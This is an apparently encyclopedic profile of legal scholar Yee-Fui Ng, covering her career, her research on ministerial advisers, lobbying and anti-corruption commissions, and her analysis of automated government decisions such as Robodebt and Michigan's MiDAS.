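# Yee-Fui Ng: Career and Work on Political Integrity and Automated Government

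## Who is Yee-Fui Ng, and what posts has she held?

Yee-Fui Ng is an Australian legal scholar and an associate professor in the Faculty of Law at Monash University in Melbourne. Her field is public law, which governs the state's powers and its dealings with individuals and includes constitutional and administrative law. Her first two books were about ministerial advisers, the partisan staff who work in ministers' private offices. She has since turned to how governments use computers to make decisions, and Cambridge University Press published *Combatting the Code*, her book on how the law regulates those decisions, in 2025.

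Ng's work on political staff and her work on artificial intelligence are both about accountability. Monash University describes her as studying "actors and institutions in the shadows of government", including ministerial advisers, lobby groups and government corporations. All of them can affect what a government does, but they are not fully covered by the rules that bind ministers and officials. Software that calculates a welfare debt raises a similar problem, and whether existing law applies to it is a question for public lawyers at least as much as for engineers. The federal Attorney-General's Department sought this kind of advice in 2019, when Ng joined a Monash team that studied the government's use of automation and other new technologies.

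### The system she studies

Australia has a Westminster system, a form of parliamentary government based on Britain's. Ministers sit in parliament, advised by impartial public servants who stay when the government changes. Public servants do not answer directly to voters. The system makes up for this through responsible government, the principle that ministers answer to parliament for what they and their departments do. If a department wrongly cancels thousands of pensions, members of parliament can question the minister, and voters can consider the answer at the next election.

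Ministerial advisers fit awkwardly into this arrangement because they are neither elected politicians nor neutral officials. A minister appoints them personally, and they normally share the minister's party loyalties. (In her 2018 book Ng calls them political advisors.) Nobody envisaged such staff when the Australian colonies federated under a single constitution in 1901. Ng pointed out in *Ministerial Advisers and the Australian Constitution* (2017) that constitutional theory still concentrates on ministers and public servants, so the status of advisers remains unsettled.

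Besides Parliament, another check on government is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government decision was lawful rather than whether it was the best one. For example, a statute might require an official to consider medical evidence before stopping a disability payment. If the official ignores the evidence, a court can set the decision aside. If the official considers it and finds it unpersuasive, the court will usually leave the decision alone, even if the judge would have been more generous.

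Asking what an official considered is harder when a computer did the work. Ng uses "automated decision-making" as an umbrella term for the rule-based systems, machine learning systems and facial recognition that governments use. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as a formula for reducing a payment as income rises. A machine learning system finds patterns in past data, and even its designers may struggle to explain a particular result. Even simple technology can do harm. Robodebt, the best-known Australian case, used automated data-matching to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

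### From legal practice to Monash

Besides working in universities, Ng practised as a solicitor at leading firms in Melbourne, London and Canberra. In government, she was a policy adviser at the federal Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a senior legal adviser at Victoria's Department of Premier and Cabinet, and a manager at the Victorian Department of Justice.

Both of her jobs with "adviser" in the title were public service posts in departments, not in a minister's private office. Her research later examined the line between the two. Neither Monash nor The Conversation, a news and commentary site where academics write, gives dates for her government posts or names the law firms. She had held all of these jobs by March 2017, but their exact order is uncertain.

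Her published biographies also omit her first degrees. Her work as a solicitor implies that she has a law degree or an equivalent qualification, but the biographies do not give the place or date.

The record is firmer from 2012, when Monash gave her two awards for doctoral study. The Monash Silver Jubilee Postgraduate Research Scholarship went to the highest-ranking PhD applicant in the university, and the Monash Postgraduate Law Dean's Award went to the highest-ranking PhD applicant in the law faculty. Patrick Emerton was her principal supervisor, and Monash awarded the doctorate in 2015. Her thesis, *The triumph of convention over law*, which went online in 2017, examines how law and parliament can hold ministerial advisers to account. "Convention" in the title means a constitutional convention, a rule that people in politics treat as binding although no court enforces it.

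She appears to have been at RMIT University, also in Melbourne, by 2016, since its Graduate School of Business and Law gave her two research awards that year. She was a lecturer in law there in March 2017, when she spoke on ministerial advisers at the Electoral Regulation Research Network's seminar *Between Law and Convention* (2017). She has also researched and taught at the Australian National University in Canberra, though Monash does not say when. Her first book, *Ministerial Advisers in Australia*, came out in 2016.

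She returned to Monash in 2018 as a senior lecturer, the rank between lecturer and associate professor in Australian universities. Her second book, *The Rise of Political Advisors in the Westminster System*, came out the same year. The Conversation's timeline still lists her as a senior lecturer, though the heading above it gives her title as associate professor. She must have been promoted by early 2022, because Policy Forum's *Yee-Fui Ng*, an author note written before a research visit to New York that year, lists her as an associate professor.

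The same note also lists her as deputy director of the Australian Centre for Justice Innovation at Monash. She still held that post in the autumn of 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Yee-Fui Ng*, a page about her research visit there, and in April 2024, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Yee-Fui Ng* (2024), an author page on an Australian public policy site. Monash's current biography omits the post and describes her as Director (Higher Degree by Research). She probably gave up the deputy directorship after April 2024, but the biographies do not date the change, and she may have held both posts for a while.

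"Higher degree by research" is the Australian term for doctorates and research master's degrees, so the directorship covers the kind of training she completed at Monash in 2015. It is an administrative role and does not change her academic rank. As of December 2026, she appears to remain an associate professor. Monash gives her that title, as does *Associate Professor Yee-Fui Ng*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) that links to work she published in 2026. One line of the ANZSOG profile calls her a "professor", but this looks like loose wording, since the heading and biography both use the lower title.

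Ng is also a Victorian convenor of the Electoral Regulation Research Network, which hosted the 2017 seminar. Her author page on Monash Lens, the university's commentary site, lists her affiliation with the Monash Data Futures Institute, which researches data and AI.

### Her standing among lawyers and in government

Ng first received recognition from outside her own universities in 2015, when she was a finalist for the inaugural Holt Prize. The Federation Press, the legal publisher behind the prize, released her first book, *Ministerial Advisers in Australia*, the following year.

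Monash has honoured her repeatedly since then. Its main award to her was the 2023 Vice-Chancellor's Award for Research Excellence by an Early Career Researcher, in the humanities, arts and social sciences category. The university describes this as its highest honour for research excellence and impact. She was also appointed to the Young Leaders Academy of EUTOPIA, an alliance of ten European universities and six partners elsewhere. According to Monash, she was the first Australian to receive such an appointment.

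Ng wrote the ninth edition of *Douglas and Jones's Administrative Law* (2024) with Jason Donnelly, Michael Morgan and Michael Head. Administrative law covers the legality of official decisions, including judicial review. The textbook may be a better sign of her standing in the discipline than her prizes, because a textbook author has to cover the whole subject, well beyond any one research interest. She has also published in specialist journals in Australia and Britain, including the *Federal Law Review*, *Public Law* and the *Law Quarterly Review*, and contributed to *The Oxford Handbook of the Australian Constitution*.

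Lawyers would give most weight to the claim that the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, has cited her work. ANZSOG, The Federation Press and AUSPUBLAW, a blog on Australian public law, all say this and add that state supreme courts, parliaments and government inquiries have cited it too. Monash says more vaguely that the High Court has "recognised" her work. None of the four identifies the case. The first three accounts are nearly identical in wording, so they probably derive from a single biography and should count as one piece of evidence. The claim may well be correct, but its importance depends on whether a judge cited her to support a central step in the reasoning, to give background in a footnote, or to disagree with her.

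Ng gave a Senate lecture at Parliament House in Canberra in 2017 on the accountability of ministerial advisers. Federal parliamentary committees have invited her to give evidence on political donations and on freedom of information, the laws that let people request documents held by government. She has also trained senior military officers at the Centre for Defence and Strategic Studies in dealing with ministerial advisers, which suggests that officials found her research on this rather specialised group useful in practice.

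Ng has also co-written commissioned reports on the regulation of political lobbying for two New South Wales agencies, the Independent Commission Against Corruption and the Electoral Commission. Monash records six submissions to government or parliamentary inquiries and similar reviews. Those it names date from 2020 to 2025 and cover privacy, human rights and technology, administrative reform and automated decision-making. Ng wrote them with colleagues, so they are weaker evidence of her individual views than her books are.

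Her research funding has grown along with these commissions. Her career total was $473,000 in the biography for her 2023 Oxford visit and is $600,500 in Monash's current one. The money came from federal and state governments, universities and international organisations.

Ng also writes and speaks for a general audience, in The Conversation and on the public broadcasters ABC and SBS. RMIT's College of Business named her its media star of the year in 2017.

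Ng has continued to work on political integrity, the older of her two subjects, since moving towards automation. From April 2025 to April 2026 she led a project on Australia's anti-corruption commissions, which investigate misconduct in public office, with support from an ANZSOG academic fellowship. Her 80-page report on the commissions' powers, accountability and effectiveness appeared in January 2026. She and Graeme Orr, another Australian scholar of electoral law, have since had an article accepted by the journal *Party Politics* on whether a state that fully funds its political parties should ban donations to them.

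## What did she find about ministerial advisers and political integrity?

Ng found that ministers can use their advisers to avoid answering to parliament, and that no constitutional convention entitles them to do so. She argued this in her 2015 doctoral thesis and her first book. Her 2017 Senate lecture is the most accessible version of the argument.

The problem grew with the number of advisers. In the lecture, Ng put the number of Commonwealth (federal) ministerial staff at 155 in 1972 and 423 in 2015, an increase of 173 per cent. New ministers understandably wanted help, because they took over departments that had recently served their opponents and had to deal with the media, the party and interest groups as well as policy. Some ministers also wanted a counterweight to officials. David Kemp, a former federal minister, said the staff system was a response to an unelected "imperial public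 service" with too much influence.

Ng argues that power moved along with the jobs. John Thwaites, a former deputy premier of Victoria, told her that a few advisers in a premier's or prime minister's office have more influence than most ministers. Another interviewee described an official opening where the organisers had reserved a front-row seat for a Victorian department head but not for the premier's chief of staff. The chief of staff told the department head to move over, and the department head did. Stories like this cannot measure influence, but Ng's interviewees, who included four former premiers, were well placed to judge it.

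Advisers were much less regulated than public servants. They were employed under the Members of Parliament (Staff) Act 1984 and, from 2008, were subject to a federal code of conduct. The code barred them from directing public servants and reserved executive decisions for ministers and officials. But it had no clear sanctions, as Lorraine Finlay pointed out in *The McMullan Principle* (2016). The relevant minister and the prime minister's chief of staff, who is also a political appointee, dealt with breaches.

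### "Children overboard" and the Hotel Windsor

In October 2001, with a federal election approaching, ministers in John Howard's government announced that asylum seekers had thrown their children overboard. Within days, several public servants learned that the story was false and told an adviser to the defence minister, but ministers kept repeating it for weeks. To support the claim, the minister's press secretary asked a public servant for two photographs. The press secretary soon learned that they showed sailors rescuing asylum seekers and their children after the boat sank, but ministers still gave them to the media as proof and did not correct the record.

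The Senate set up a committee to find out what the government had known and when. Advisers had handled the information that passed between officials and ministers, so their evidence mattered. Ng uses the affair to explain what she calls an accountability gap, which develops in three stages. First, the minister does not appear before the committee. Neither house of parliament normally summons members of the other, so a lower house minister can refuse to appear before an upper house inquiry. In this case the minister declined three invitations, according to Finlay. Next, the minister blames the advisers or avoids being associated with what they did. Finally, the government bars the advisers from appearing. Howard justified this by citing a convention that ministerial staff do not give evidence to parliamentary committees.

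The Senate committee concluded that advisers had played a significant part in the failure to correct the record, but it never questioned any of them. It believed it had the power to summon them but chose not to, because advisers who obeyed their ministers instead would have risked punishment for contempt.

The blaming stage is easier to see in the Hotel Windsor affair of 2010. Peta Duke, a media adviser to Victoria's planning minister, accidentally emailed an ABC journalist a media plan meant for her manager. The plan described a sham public consultation on the $260 million redevelopment of the Windsor, a well-known Melbourne hotel. The minister denied knowing about the plan and said Duke had used "poetic licence". When a committee of the state's upper house summoned four media advisers, the Attorney-General, Rob Hulls, directed them not to attend, and he too claimed that a convention protected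 them.

The committee was still trying when the parliament expired that November. Finlay recounts that the Victorian Ombudsman later interviewed 38 witnesses, including staff who had refused to give evidence to the committee, and all cooperated. Hulls had defended the convention as keeping communications between ministers and advisers secure. An Ombudsman's interview is less public than a parliamentary hearing, but the advisers' cooperation suggests that an outsider could question them without making their jobs impossible.

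### Did a convention exist?

The law favours parliament. Section 49 of the Australian Constitution gave the federal houses the powers that Britain's House of Commons held in 1901, including the power to compel witnesses to attend and answer questions. Ng explained that a committee cannot punish a witness who refuses, but it can report the refusal to its house. Under a 1987 Act, the house can then imprison the person for six months or impose a $5,000 fine. During the "children overboard" inquiry, the Clerk of the Senate advised that ministerial staff had no immunity from these powers, while the Clerk of the House of Representatives saw a "reasonable case" for giving them one.

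A convention could still matter, because politicians might feel obliged not to use a power that the law gives them. Scholars disagree about whether a convention needs a good reason behind it, but most look at whether politicians believe it binds them. To find out, Ng interviewed 22 current and former ministers and members of parliament from federal and state politics.

None of the nine Commonwealth politicians believed in the blanket convention Howard had claimed, under which advisers could never appear before committees. Six thought there was no binding convention, and two thought there was one that allowed advisers to appear voluntarily or in exceptional circumstances. Ng's subtotals do not add up to nine, but this does not affect the main result.

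Some of those who rejected the blanket rule still disliked the idea of advisers giving evidence. Peter Costello, a former senior minister in Howard's government, thought it would look weak for a minister to send advisers to "take the rap". Anna Burke, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, was more willing to call them. She saw no need for parliament to hear about advice on the colour of a prime minister's tie, but thought advisers should answer for policy advice on a controversial event.

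In Victoria, every interviewee but one rejected the convention, including ten politicians who did not feel bound by it. The exception was John Brumby, the premier at the time of the Hotel Windsor affair, who called it "long-standing". He argued that committees need some limit on whom they can call, and asked whether they would next summon a minister's executive assistant or partner. Ng agreed that there must be a limit but replied that advisers, unlike partners, perform significant public functions. Steve Bracks, another former premier, said that if a minister has to attend, the same test should apply to the adviser.

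These are small numbers, and former politicians lose nothing by rejecting a rule. Brumby's government had relied on this one. But a convention depends on general acceptance, so a few senior dissenters from both major parties are stronger evidence against the claim than they would be in an opinion poll. Several interviewees also said that politicians would change their position when they moved between government and opposition, which suggests that politicians don't think the rule binds them.

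### The McMullan principle

The argument for exempting advisers from appearing before committees is based on responsible government. In a 1995 debate about whether David Epstein, the head of a government media service, should appear before a Senate committee, Labor senator Bob McMullan argued that staff are accountable to the minister, and the minister is accountable to parliament. This became known as the McMullan principle, although the Senate rejected his argument and ordered Epstein to appear, which he did.

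Finlay gives two justifications for the principle. Ministers are supposed to answer for everything their staff do, so parliament should question the minister. Advisers also need to speak frankly in private, and they may hold back if a committee can later make them repeat what they said.

Finlay nevertheless reached the same conclusion as Ng, that the principle is not a convention. She relied partly on an early account of Ng's interviews, so their agreement about what politicians believe is not independent evidence. Her examples of what politicians have done are separate evidence. In 1975, private secretaries to the prime minister and another minister testified before a Senate committee. In 2004, a New South Wales committee summoned a minister's chief of staff who had twice declined to attend, and he appeared.

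Ian Killey, who wrote a book on Australia's constitutional conventions, takes the opposite view. He points out that committees often assert a power to call advisers and then do nothing when the government refuses, and reads this as silent acceptance of a convention. Finlay's explanation is that enforcement is difficult and politically awkward. In the "children overboard" inquiry, the Senate committee did not accept the government's claim but chose not to summon advisers because it was worried about fairness to them, which supports Finlay's view. Killey is right, though, that the inaction needs explaining, and ministers have little reason to worry about a power that committees seldom enforce.

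Ng argues that advisers could appear before parliamentary committees, as public servants routinely do. Public servants also answer to ministers, who answer to parliament, yet they explain to committees what happened and the minister still takes responsibility for it. She adds that ministers have a strong incentive to take credit and pass on blame, so it is unsafe to assume that they will answer for their staff. McMullan himself later said that either ministers must accept responsibility for what their staff do or the staff must be accountable.

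Practice in the states also supports her argument. Advisers had appeared before committees five times in South Australia, and their appearance was uncontroversial in Western Australia. Geoff Gallop, a former Western Australian premier, told Ng that a minister should not be able to plead ignorance while the minister's advisers avoid the same questions.

Her comparison with public servants is weaker on confidentiality, because an adviser works more closely with the minister and shares the minister's party interests. Finlay would let committees call advisers but limit the questions. Senators may not ask public servants for their opinions on policy, and she would protect advisers in a similar way. A committee could then ask whether an adviser had passed on a warning from officials, the crucial question in 2001, but not what the adviser thought of the government's refugee policy.

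### The thesis and the two books

In her thesis, Ng considered whether courts could hold advisers accountable instead. She concluded that administrative law can help people harmed by an adviser's actions, but that it covers only a small proportion of what advisers do. If an adviser dictates a decision that a statute leaves to an official, a court may be able to set the decision aside. When an adviser withholds bad news or briefs a journalist, there is usually no such decision to challenge. Ng preferred parliament as the main remedy because a committee can ask about both.

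That remedy depends on politicians, and in the lecture Ng conceded that neither major party has much reason to push hard for it. Greg Barber, who led the Victorian Greens, told her more bluntly that Labor and the Liberals had agreed to leave advisers outside any formal system. Ng traced the failure to three ways of thinking about government. Lawyers look to the Constitution and the courts, politicians to parliament and the parties, and managers to efficiency. Advisers suited the managerial aim of making government more responsive to ministers, but nobody had adjusted the legal and political controls to fit them. She later used the same three headings for automated decisions.

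Ng turned this research into *Ministerial Advisers in Australia* (2016), the first comprehensive study of how law and parliament regulate Australian advisers. Her proposed reforms include guidelines for advisers' appearances before parliamentary committees and a place for advisers in the wider integrity system. She also discusses having judges enforce committee summonses, which would take that decision away from the political parties.

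Gonzalo Villalta Puig, who reviewed the book for the *Monash University Law Review*, found its argument "irresistible" and praised its mix of interviews and legal analysis. The journal belongs to the law school where Ng earned her doctorate, and The Federation Press chose favourable extracts for its page on the book. In one of those extracts, the *Queensland Law Reporter*'s reviewer thought judicial review of advisers "spectacularly inadequate", which is harsher than Ng's own assessment but supports her choice of parliament over the courts.

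Federal law has changed since she wrote. After a 2021 review of workplace culture at Parliament House, Parliament amended the Members of Parliament (Staff) Act in 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission opened the same year and can investigate ministers' staff as well as ministers, which brings advisers further into the integrity system, as Ng had wanted. These reforms deal with employment and corruption and don't address an adviser's duty to answer a Senate committee about an ordinary political controversy.

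In *The Rise of Political Advisors in the Westminster System*, Ng (2018) extended the study to the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Canada. She covers the advisers' rise, their relations with the civil service, scandals and regulation, and ends with how to realign the Westminster system. An Australian study alone cannot show whether the trouble comes from local politics or from the system these countries share. Other evidence points to the system. In New Zealand, Lucy Hare found a similar tension between the secrecy of ministers' personal appointees and the need to hold them accountable. Britain has tried to define the job more broadly through its 2015 code, under which special advisers serve the whole government as well as the minister who appoints them.

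### Lobbyists, anti-corruption commissions and donations

Lobbyists, like ministerial advisers, influence ministers but have no formal place in the constitution. Ng has studied them with Joo-Cheong Tham of Melbourne Law School, first in a 2014 report for the New South Wales Electoral Commission and then in a discussion paper for the state's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC). The discussion paper is part of ICAC's *The regulation of lobbying, access and influence in NSW* (2019). Ng and Tham reason that people have a democratic right to approach their government, so they include the freedom to lobby with transparency, integrity and fairness among the principles that regulation should serve.

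They found the state's register of lobbyists much too narrow by that standard. Only third-party lobbyists, who work for paying clients, had to register. A mining company that hired a lobbying firm would appear on the register through the firm, but one that used its own staff would not. Queensland had a similar rule, and its integrity commissioner estimated that it covered perhaps 20 per cent of corporate lobbying. Registered lobbyists in New South Wales also did not have to disclose whom they had met or what they had discussed, although ministers published summaries of their diaries.

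Governments have been slow to act on this advice. Ng and Tham judged in 2019 that New South Wales had adequately implemented only six of the 22 recommendations in their 2014 report. ICAC took a similar view of the law in June 2021, calling for new legislation or significant reform. A 2025–26 policy brief from the Parliament of Australia, which cites Ng on how many lobbyists work in-house, found that the federal lobbying scheme had fallen behind other Australian and foreign schemes.

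Ng and Gray (2024), in *Robust Watchdogs, Toothless Tigers, or Kangaroo Courts*, traced the history of ICAC and Australia's other anti-corruption commissions, and how parliaments have changed their powers. Appleby, Ng and Brown (2024) reviewed the research on public reporting for a Queensland inquiry and found very little on the inquiry's questions, such as how to weigh a public report against the damage to someone's reputation.

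For *Anti-Corruption Commissions*, Ng (2026) later interviewed 58 people from all nine Australian jurisdictions. All of them thought that commissions need coercive powers, such as compulsory questioning and phone interception, because corruption happens in secret. They also agreed that public reports are important. Public hearings are more contentious because they can ruin the reputation of someone who has done nothing wrong. Even so, 55 of the 58 supported some power to hold them, and the three who wholly opposed it were all politicians.

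The interviewees believed that commissions act independently in practice. But a government that dislikes an investigation can cut a commission's budget or powers, or press its head to resign. Ng therefore recommends that commissioners serve a single seven-year term, that a bipartisan parliamentary committee be able at least to veto appointments, and that the government of the day not control the commissions' funding. She also recommends checks on the commissions. A commission would have to justify a public hearing in writing to an independent inspector before holding it. If a commission forced people to incriminate themselves, prosecutors could not use that evidence against them in a criminal trial.

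The near-unanimity on powers carries less weight because 23 of the interviewees were current or former commissioners or their deputies. Ng describes the group as integrity officials and their champions in parliament. People whom a commission had wrongly accused might have given different answers about public hearings. The insiders' criticisms of their own system are more revealing. Some thought the parliamentary committees that oversee commissions lacked the skill or interest to do so properly, and several said investigations were slow. Almost all believed that commissions had reduced corruption since the 1980s, but Ng calls this evidence anecdotal and notes that corruption is hard to measure over time.

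Ng has been wary of banning political donations. South Australia has banned donations to parties and candidates, except for limited membership fees, and replaced them with public funding. Orr's *An election-funding first, but at what cost* (2024) described the plan as the first of its kind in any democracy. In *Sanitised or sterilised* (2026), Orr and Ng accept that a ban protects parties from donors who want favours. But they object that parties already have weak ties to society, and that a party that no longer needs to ask its supporters for money may lose another reason to stay in touch with them.

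## How did she come to write about automation and AI in government?

Ng began publishing on automated government in 2019, the year after her second book on advisers came out. Her earliest article on the subject responded to a court ruling about a letter from the tax office. She later explained why she wrote *Combatting the Code*, but does not appear to have said what first drew her to the subject.

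### The tax office's letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the taxpayer owed income tax and a large interest charge. He asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter over a deputy commissioner's signature block, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, supposedly including the interest. In fact that sum excluded about A$335,000 in interest, and the office had not yet decided whether to waive it. An officer had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without checking it.

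In May 2015 the office refused to waive all the interest, and a year later it waived part. The taxpayer argued that the 2014 letter was already a decision to waive the whole amount. Two of the three judges rejected this because nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of deliberation, assessment or analysis and an outward expression of the result.

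Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because computers can now make all or part of a decision without human thought. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, which left the majority's test in place.

In *Deliberation and automation* (2019), Ng and Maria O'Sullivan, another Monash legal academic, used the case to ask whether an automated decision is a "decision" under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, the main federal statute on judicial review. A person who relies on the Act must normally show that there was a decision to challenge. If software calculates a debt and sends the notice without any official looking at the file, the person faces a demand for money, but on the majority's test there may be no decision for a court to review. Ng and O'Sullivan called for a more flexible reading of existing principles, or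 for new ones.

The majority's test is easier to defend on the facts of *Pintarich* than as a general rule. Nobody at the tax office had decided to waive the interest, and the taxpayer was trying to hold the office to a clerical mistake. But an agency that automates its debt notices has chosen to issue them without a person deciding each one. If the test prevents courts from reviewing those notices, agencies have what Ng and her colleagues later called a "perverse incentive" to automate.

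Others had noticed the problem before Ng and O'Sullivan. Anna Huggins, another Australian public lawyer, had analysed the ruling in AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). In 2003, the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, had listed the tax office, the Department of Defence and other major agencies as users of automated systems.

### The government project and Robodebt

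In March 2019 Monash's Castan Centre for Human Rights Law won an A$130,000 tender to write a legal issues paper on automation for the federal Attorney-General's Department, according to Ng's (2019) *Attorney-General’s Consultancy on Artificial Intelligence and Automation*. O'Sullivan led a team of Ng, Moira Paterson and Normann Witzleb on the project from 1 April to 28 June. They interviewed departments and agencies about their use of rule-based systems, machine learning and chatbots, and asked non-government bodies about the implications. The department planned to draw on their recommendations for a government-wide strategy on regulating AI.

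The team's brief included Robodebt, which was still running. The scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, with tax office records. Those records showed total income over a long period, often a year, but a person's benefit depended on income in each fortnight. Robodebt spread the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings.

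An invented example with simplified benefit rules shows what could go wrong. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$13,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight. It produces a debt claim of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

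Centrelink had previously selected about 7 per cent of such mismatches for staff to review. From July 2016 the system sent letters automatically, and recipients had to disprove the debt, often without knowing how Centrelink had calculated it. A Senate inquiry and an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, found serious harm to poor and mentally ill people, with reports of suicide.

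Ng put the number of people with incorrect or inflated debts at over 450,000 in 2021 and at over 600,000 in her 2025 book. She cites a 2017 Senate report for the higher number, but the scheme continued for more than two years after that, so the report cannot have given a final count. She also gives 600,000 as the size of the later class action, which may have included people whose debts did not depend on averaging. The lower figure is therefore a safer estimate of how many people had wrongly calculated debts.

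In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, in orders both sides had agreed to, that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government then settled the class action for A$112 million without admitting liability. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 and condemned the scheme's "venality, incompetence and cowardice". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

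### From data to remedy

The project team then wrote a long journal article, *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), which follows an automated decision through three stages: the government collects and shares data, the person seeks an explanation, and the person seeks a remedy in court. A failure at one stage makes the next harder. For example, someone who doesn't know that Centrelink averaged her income can hardly argue that averaging was the mistake.

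Australian privacy law had no specific rules for automated decisions when Ng and her co-authors wrote. Explanations could also be hard to get, even from the agency responsible. In a 2011 tribunal case, a department's representative could not say how the computer had worked out a young person's allowance, because the department could no longer reproduce the calculation. The amount turned out to be correct, but the tribunal member warned that people cannot challenge what they don't understand. Freedom of information law also gave little help. In 2015 the same tribunal ruled that the Electoral Commission's vote-counting code was a trade secret, even though a public body had developed it.

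The *Pintarich* test remained an obstacle at the remedy stage. The Constitution also lets the High Court review the actions of an "officer of the Commonwealth", but courts have taken this to mean a human being. Ng and colleagues thought a court might still review what an official did based on a computer's result, such as deducting money from a pension. They also pointed to statutes on migration, social security and other subjects that treat a computer's decision as an official's own. These provisions make the gap in judicial review narrower than *Pintarich* alone suggests, but they also allow governments to automate decisions that call for judgment.

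The article compares Robodebt with SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, to show what stronger rights could do. SyRI combined up to 17 categories of government data, including tax, land and vehicle records, and flagged people who seemed likely to be breaking the law. The government used it only in certain low-income neighbourhoods of four cities and did not tell people when the software flagged them.

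In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that governments may use new technology against fraud, but found that this law did not fairly balance that aim against privacy. The government had kept its risk model secret, so the judges could not check its account of how SyRI worked. The government did not appeal the ruling.

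Australia has no federal human rights charter, so Robodebt's opponents could not make the same argument. The 2019 orders concerned one debtor, Deana Amato, and a faulty method of calculation. They did not require the government to explain automated debts, and a similar scheme with better data might be lawful. The contrast is partly due to chance, because the government conceded Amato's case before the court could give a full judgment. Litigation also helped to end Robodebt. But Ng and colleagues are right about the difference in reach. An Australian whom a secret system had marked as suspicious, without claiming a debt, would have had much weaker grounds for a court case than the Dutch claimants did.

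Their main recommendations follow the same three stages:

- **Data:** Australia should adopt safeguards similar to those in European data protection law, which limits decisions that a computer makes alone when they significantly affect someone.
- **Explanation:** Agencies should give a plain-language explanation of an automated decision, and a technical one where an expert needs to check it. Freedom of information law should cover information as well as documents, and trade secrecy should not block access to what people need to understand an algorithm that affects them.
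- **Remedy:** Parliament should amend the 1977 judicial review statute so that "decision" includes one that an automated system makes wholly or partly.

They also wanted a government-wide framework for designing and auditing automated systems, and a complaints process like the one for discrimination claims. Overall, they thought Australians could "by and large" rely on existing institutions to challenge many government decisions, but that particular parts of the law needed repair.

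### The Kerr Committee's institutions

Ng (2021) returned to those institutions on her own in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, part of a series marking 50 years since the Kerr Committee's report. The committee, chaired by John Kerr (not the dissenting judge in *Pintarich*), had proposed much of Australia's modern system for challenging officials' decisions. Its report led to the 1977 judicial review statute, the Ombudsman and a general tribunal for merits review, which reconsiders decisions and can replace them with better ones. Freedom of information and privacy laws followed in the 1980s.

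Ng argued that this system assumed human decision-makers and paper records. In merits review, for example, a tribunal considers whether a decision is the "correct or preferable" one, which it may be unable to judge if it cannot understand how the computer reached the decision. Most of her proposed reforms came from the 2020 article, but she added an emphasis on prevention. She wanted the Ombudsman, or a revived Administrative Review Council, to examine large schemes like Robodebt before they began. Parliament re-established the council in 2024.

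She praised the Ombudsman for investigating Robodebt in 2017 and 2019 and for prompting changes in the departments, but this seems too generous. In the 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the system's fairness, transparency and usability, and said better design and testing could have avoided many of the problems. The unlawful averaging continued for more than two years after the report. Robodebt supports her proposal to examine schemes in advance more strongly than it supports her confidence in the Ombudsman's existing role.

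### New York, Oxford and more submissions

For her next research project, Ng looked beyond Australia as a 2021–22 Fulbright scholar. Fulbright Australia's *2021 Alumni* lists her among its postdoctoral award-holders. On a visit to New York University planned for 2022, she studied the digital welfare state, meaning the use of digital data and technology to run, police and enforce welfare programmes. Her project was probably *Digitising Disadvantage*, a public law study that the Fulbright Scholar Program lists at the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, part of NYU's law school. The listing does not name the scholar, but the field and host match hers.

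Ng was already working on the book when she went to Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights in the autumn of 2023, on her first sabbatical. The University of Oxford described it as a study of whether public law in Britain, the United States and Australia could deal with automated decisions. She later said she had discussed the subject with academics, civil society groups and political advisers on her travels.

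She also did more practical work in Australia. From November 2020 to June 2021 she was part of a multidisciplinary research team, led by Colin Duffield, that studied electronic approval of planning and building permits. In January 2023 she contributed to another group submission to government, on public administration and automation.

Ng's most recent submission listed by Monash University, dated 15 January 2025, is on transparency and accountability in automated decisions. It appears to respond to *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department's consultation on how to carry out the royal commission's recommendations for regulating such decisions. In November 2025, Ng complained that the consultation had still not produced a report and called the pace of reform "glacial".

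In the same year as *Combatting the Code*, she and Matthew Groves edited the collection *Automation in Governance*, which includes a chapter she wrote with Gray on AI and the "cult of innovation" in government.

### Her stated reason for the book

Replying to reviewers in *Combatting the Code book forum*, Ng (2025) said three scandals led her to write the book: Robodebt, Michigan's automated unemployment system and the British Post Office's prosecutions. She wanted to know how things had gone so wrong in advanced democracies with sophisticated checks and balances.

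Michigan's system, MiDAS, treated discrepancies in unemployment claims as evidence of fraud. Ng (2025) writes in *Technology and Public Law*, the book's opening chapter, that MiDAS falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state seized their tax refunds, took money from their wages and imposed penalties of four times the sum supposedly owed. About 1,100 of them filed for bankruptcy. In 2017 the unemployment agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, and a class action settled for US$20 million in January 2023.

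Ng writes that Governor Rick Snyder decided on MiDAS in 2001, and in *Robogovt* (2025), a post on her publisher's blog, she gives 2001 as the year it began. Snyder did not become governor until January 2011, and MiDAS started work in 2013, so the date is a mistake, perhaps for 2011. She also gives the system a 93 per cent error rate, citing a 2016 report by Michigan's Auditor General. That rate most likely covers only the fraud findings that the computer made without human involvement, which the state later reviewed, and not everything MiDAS did.

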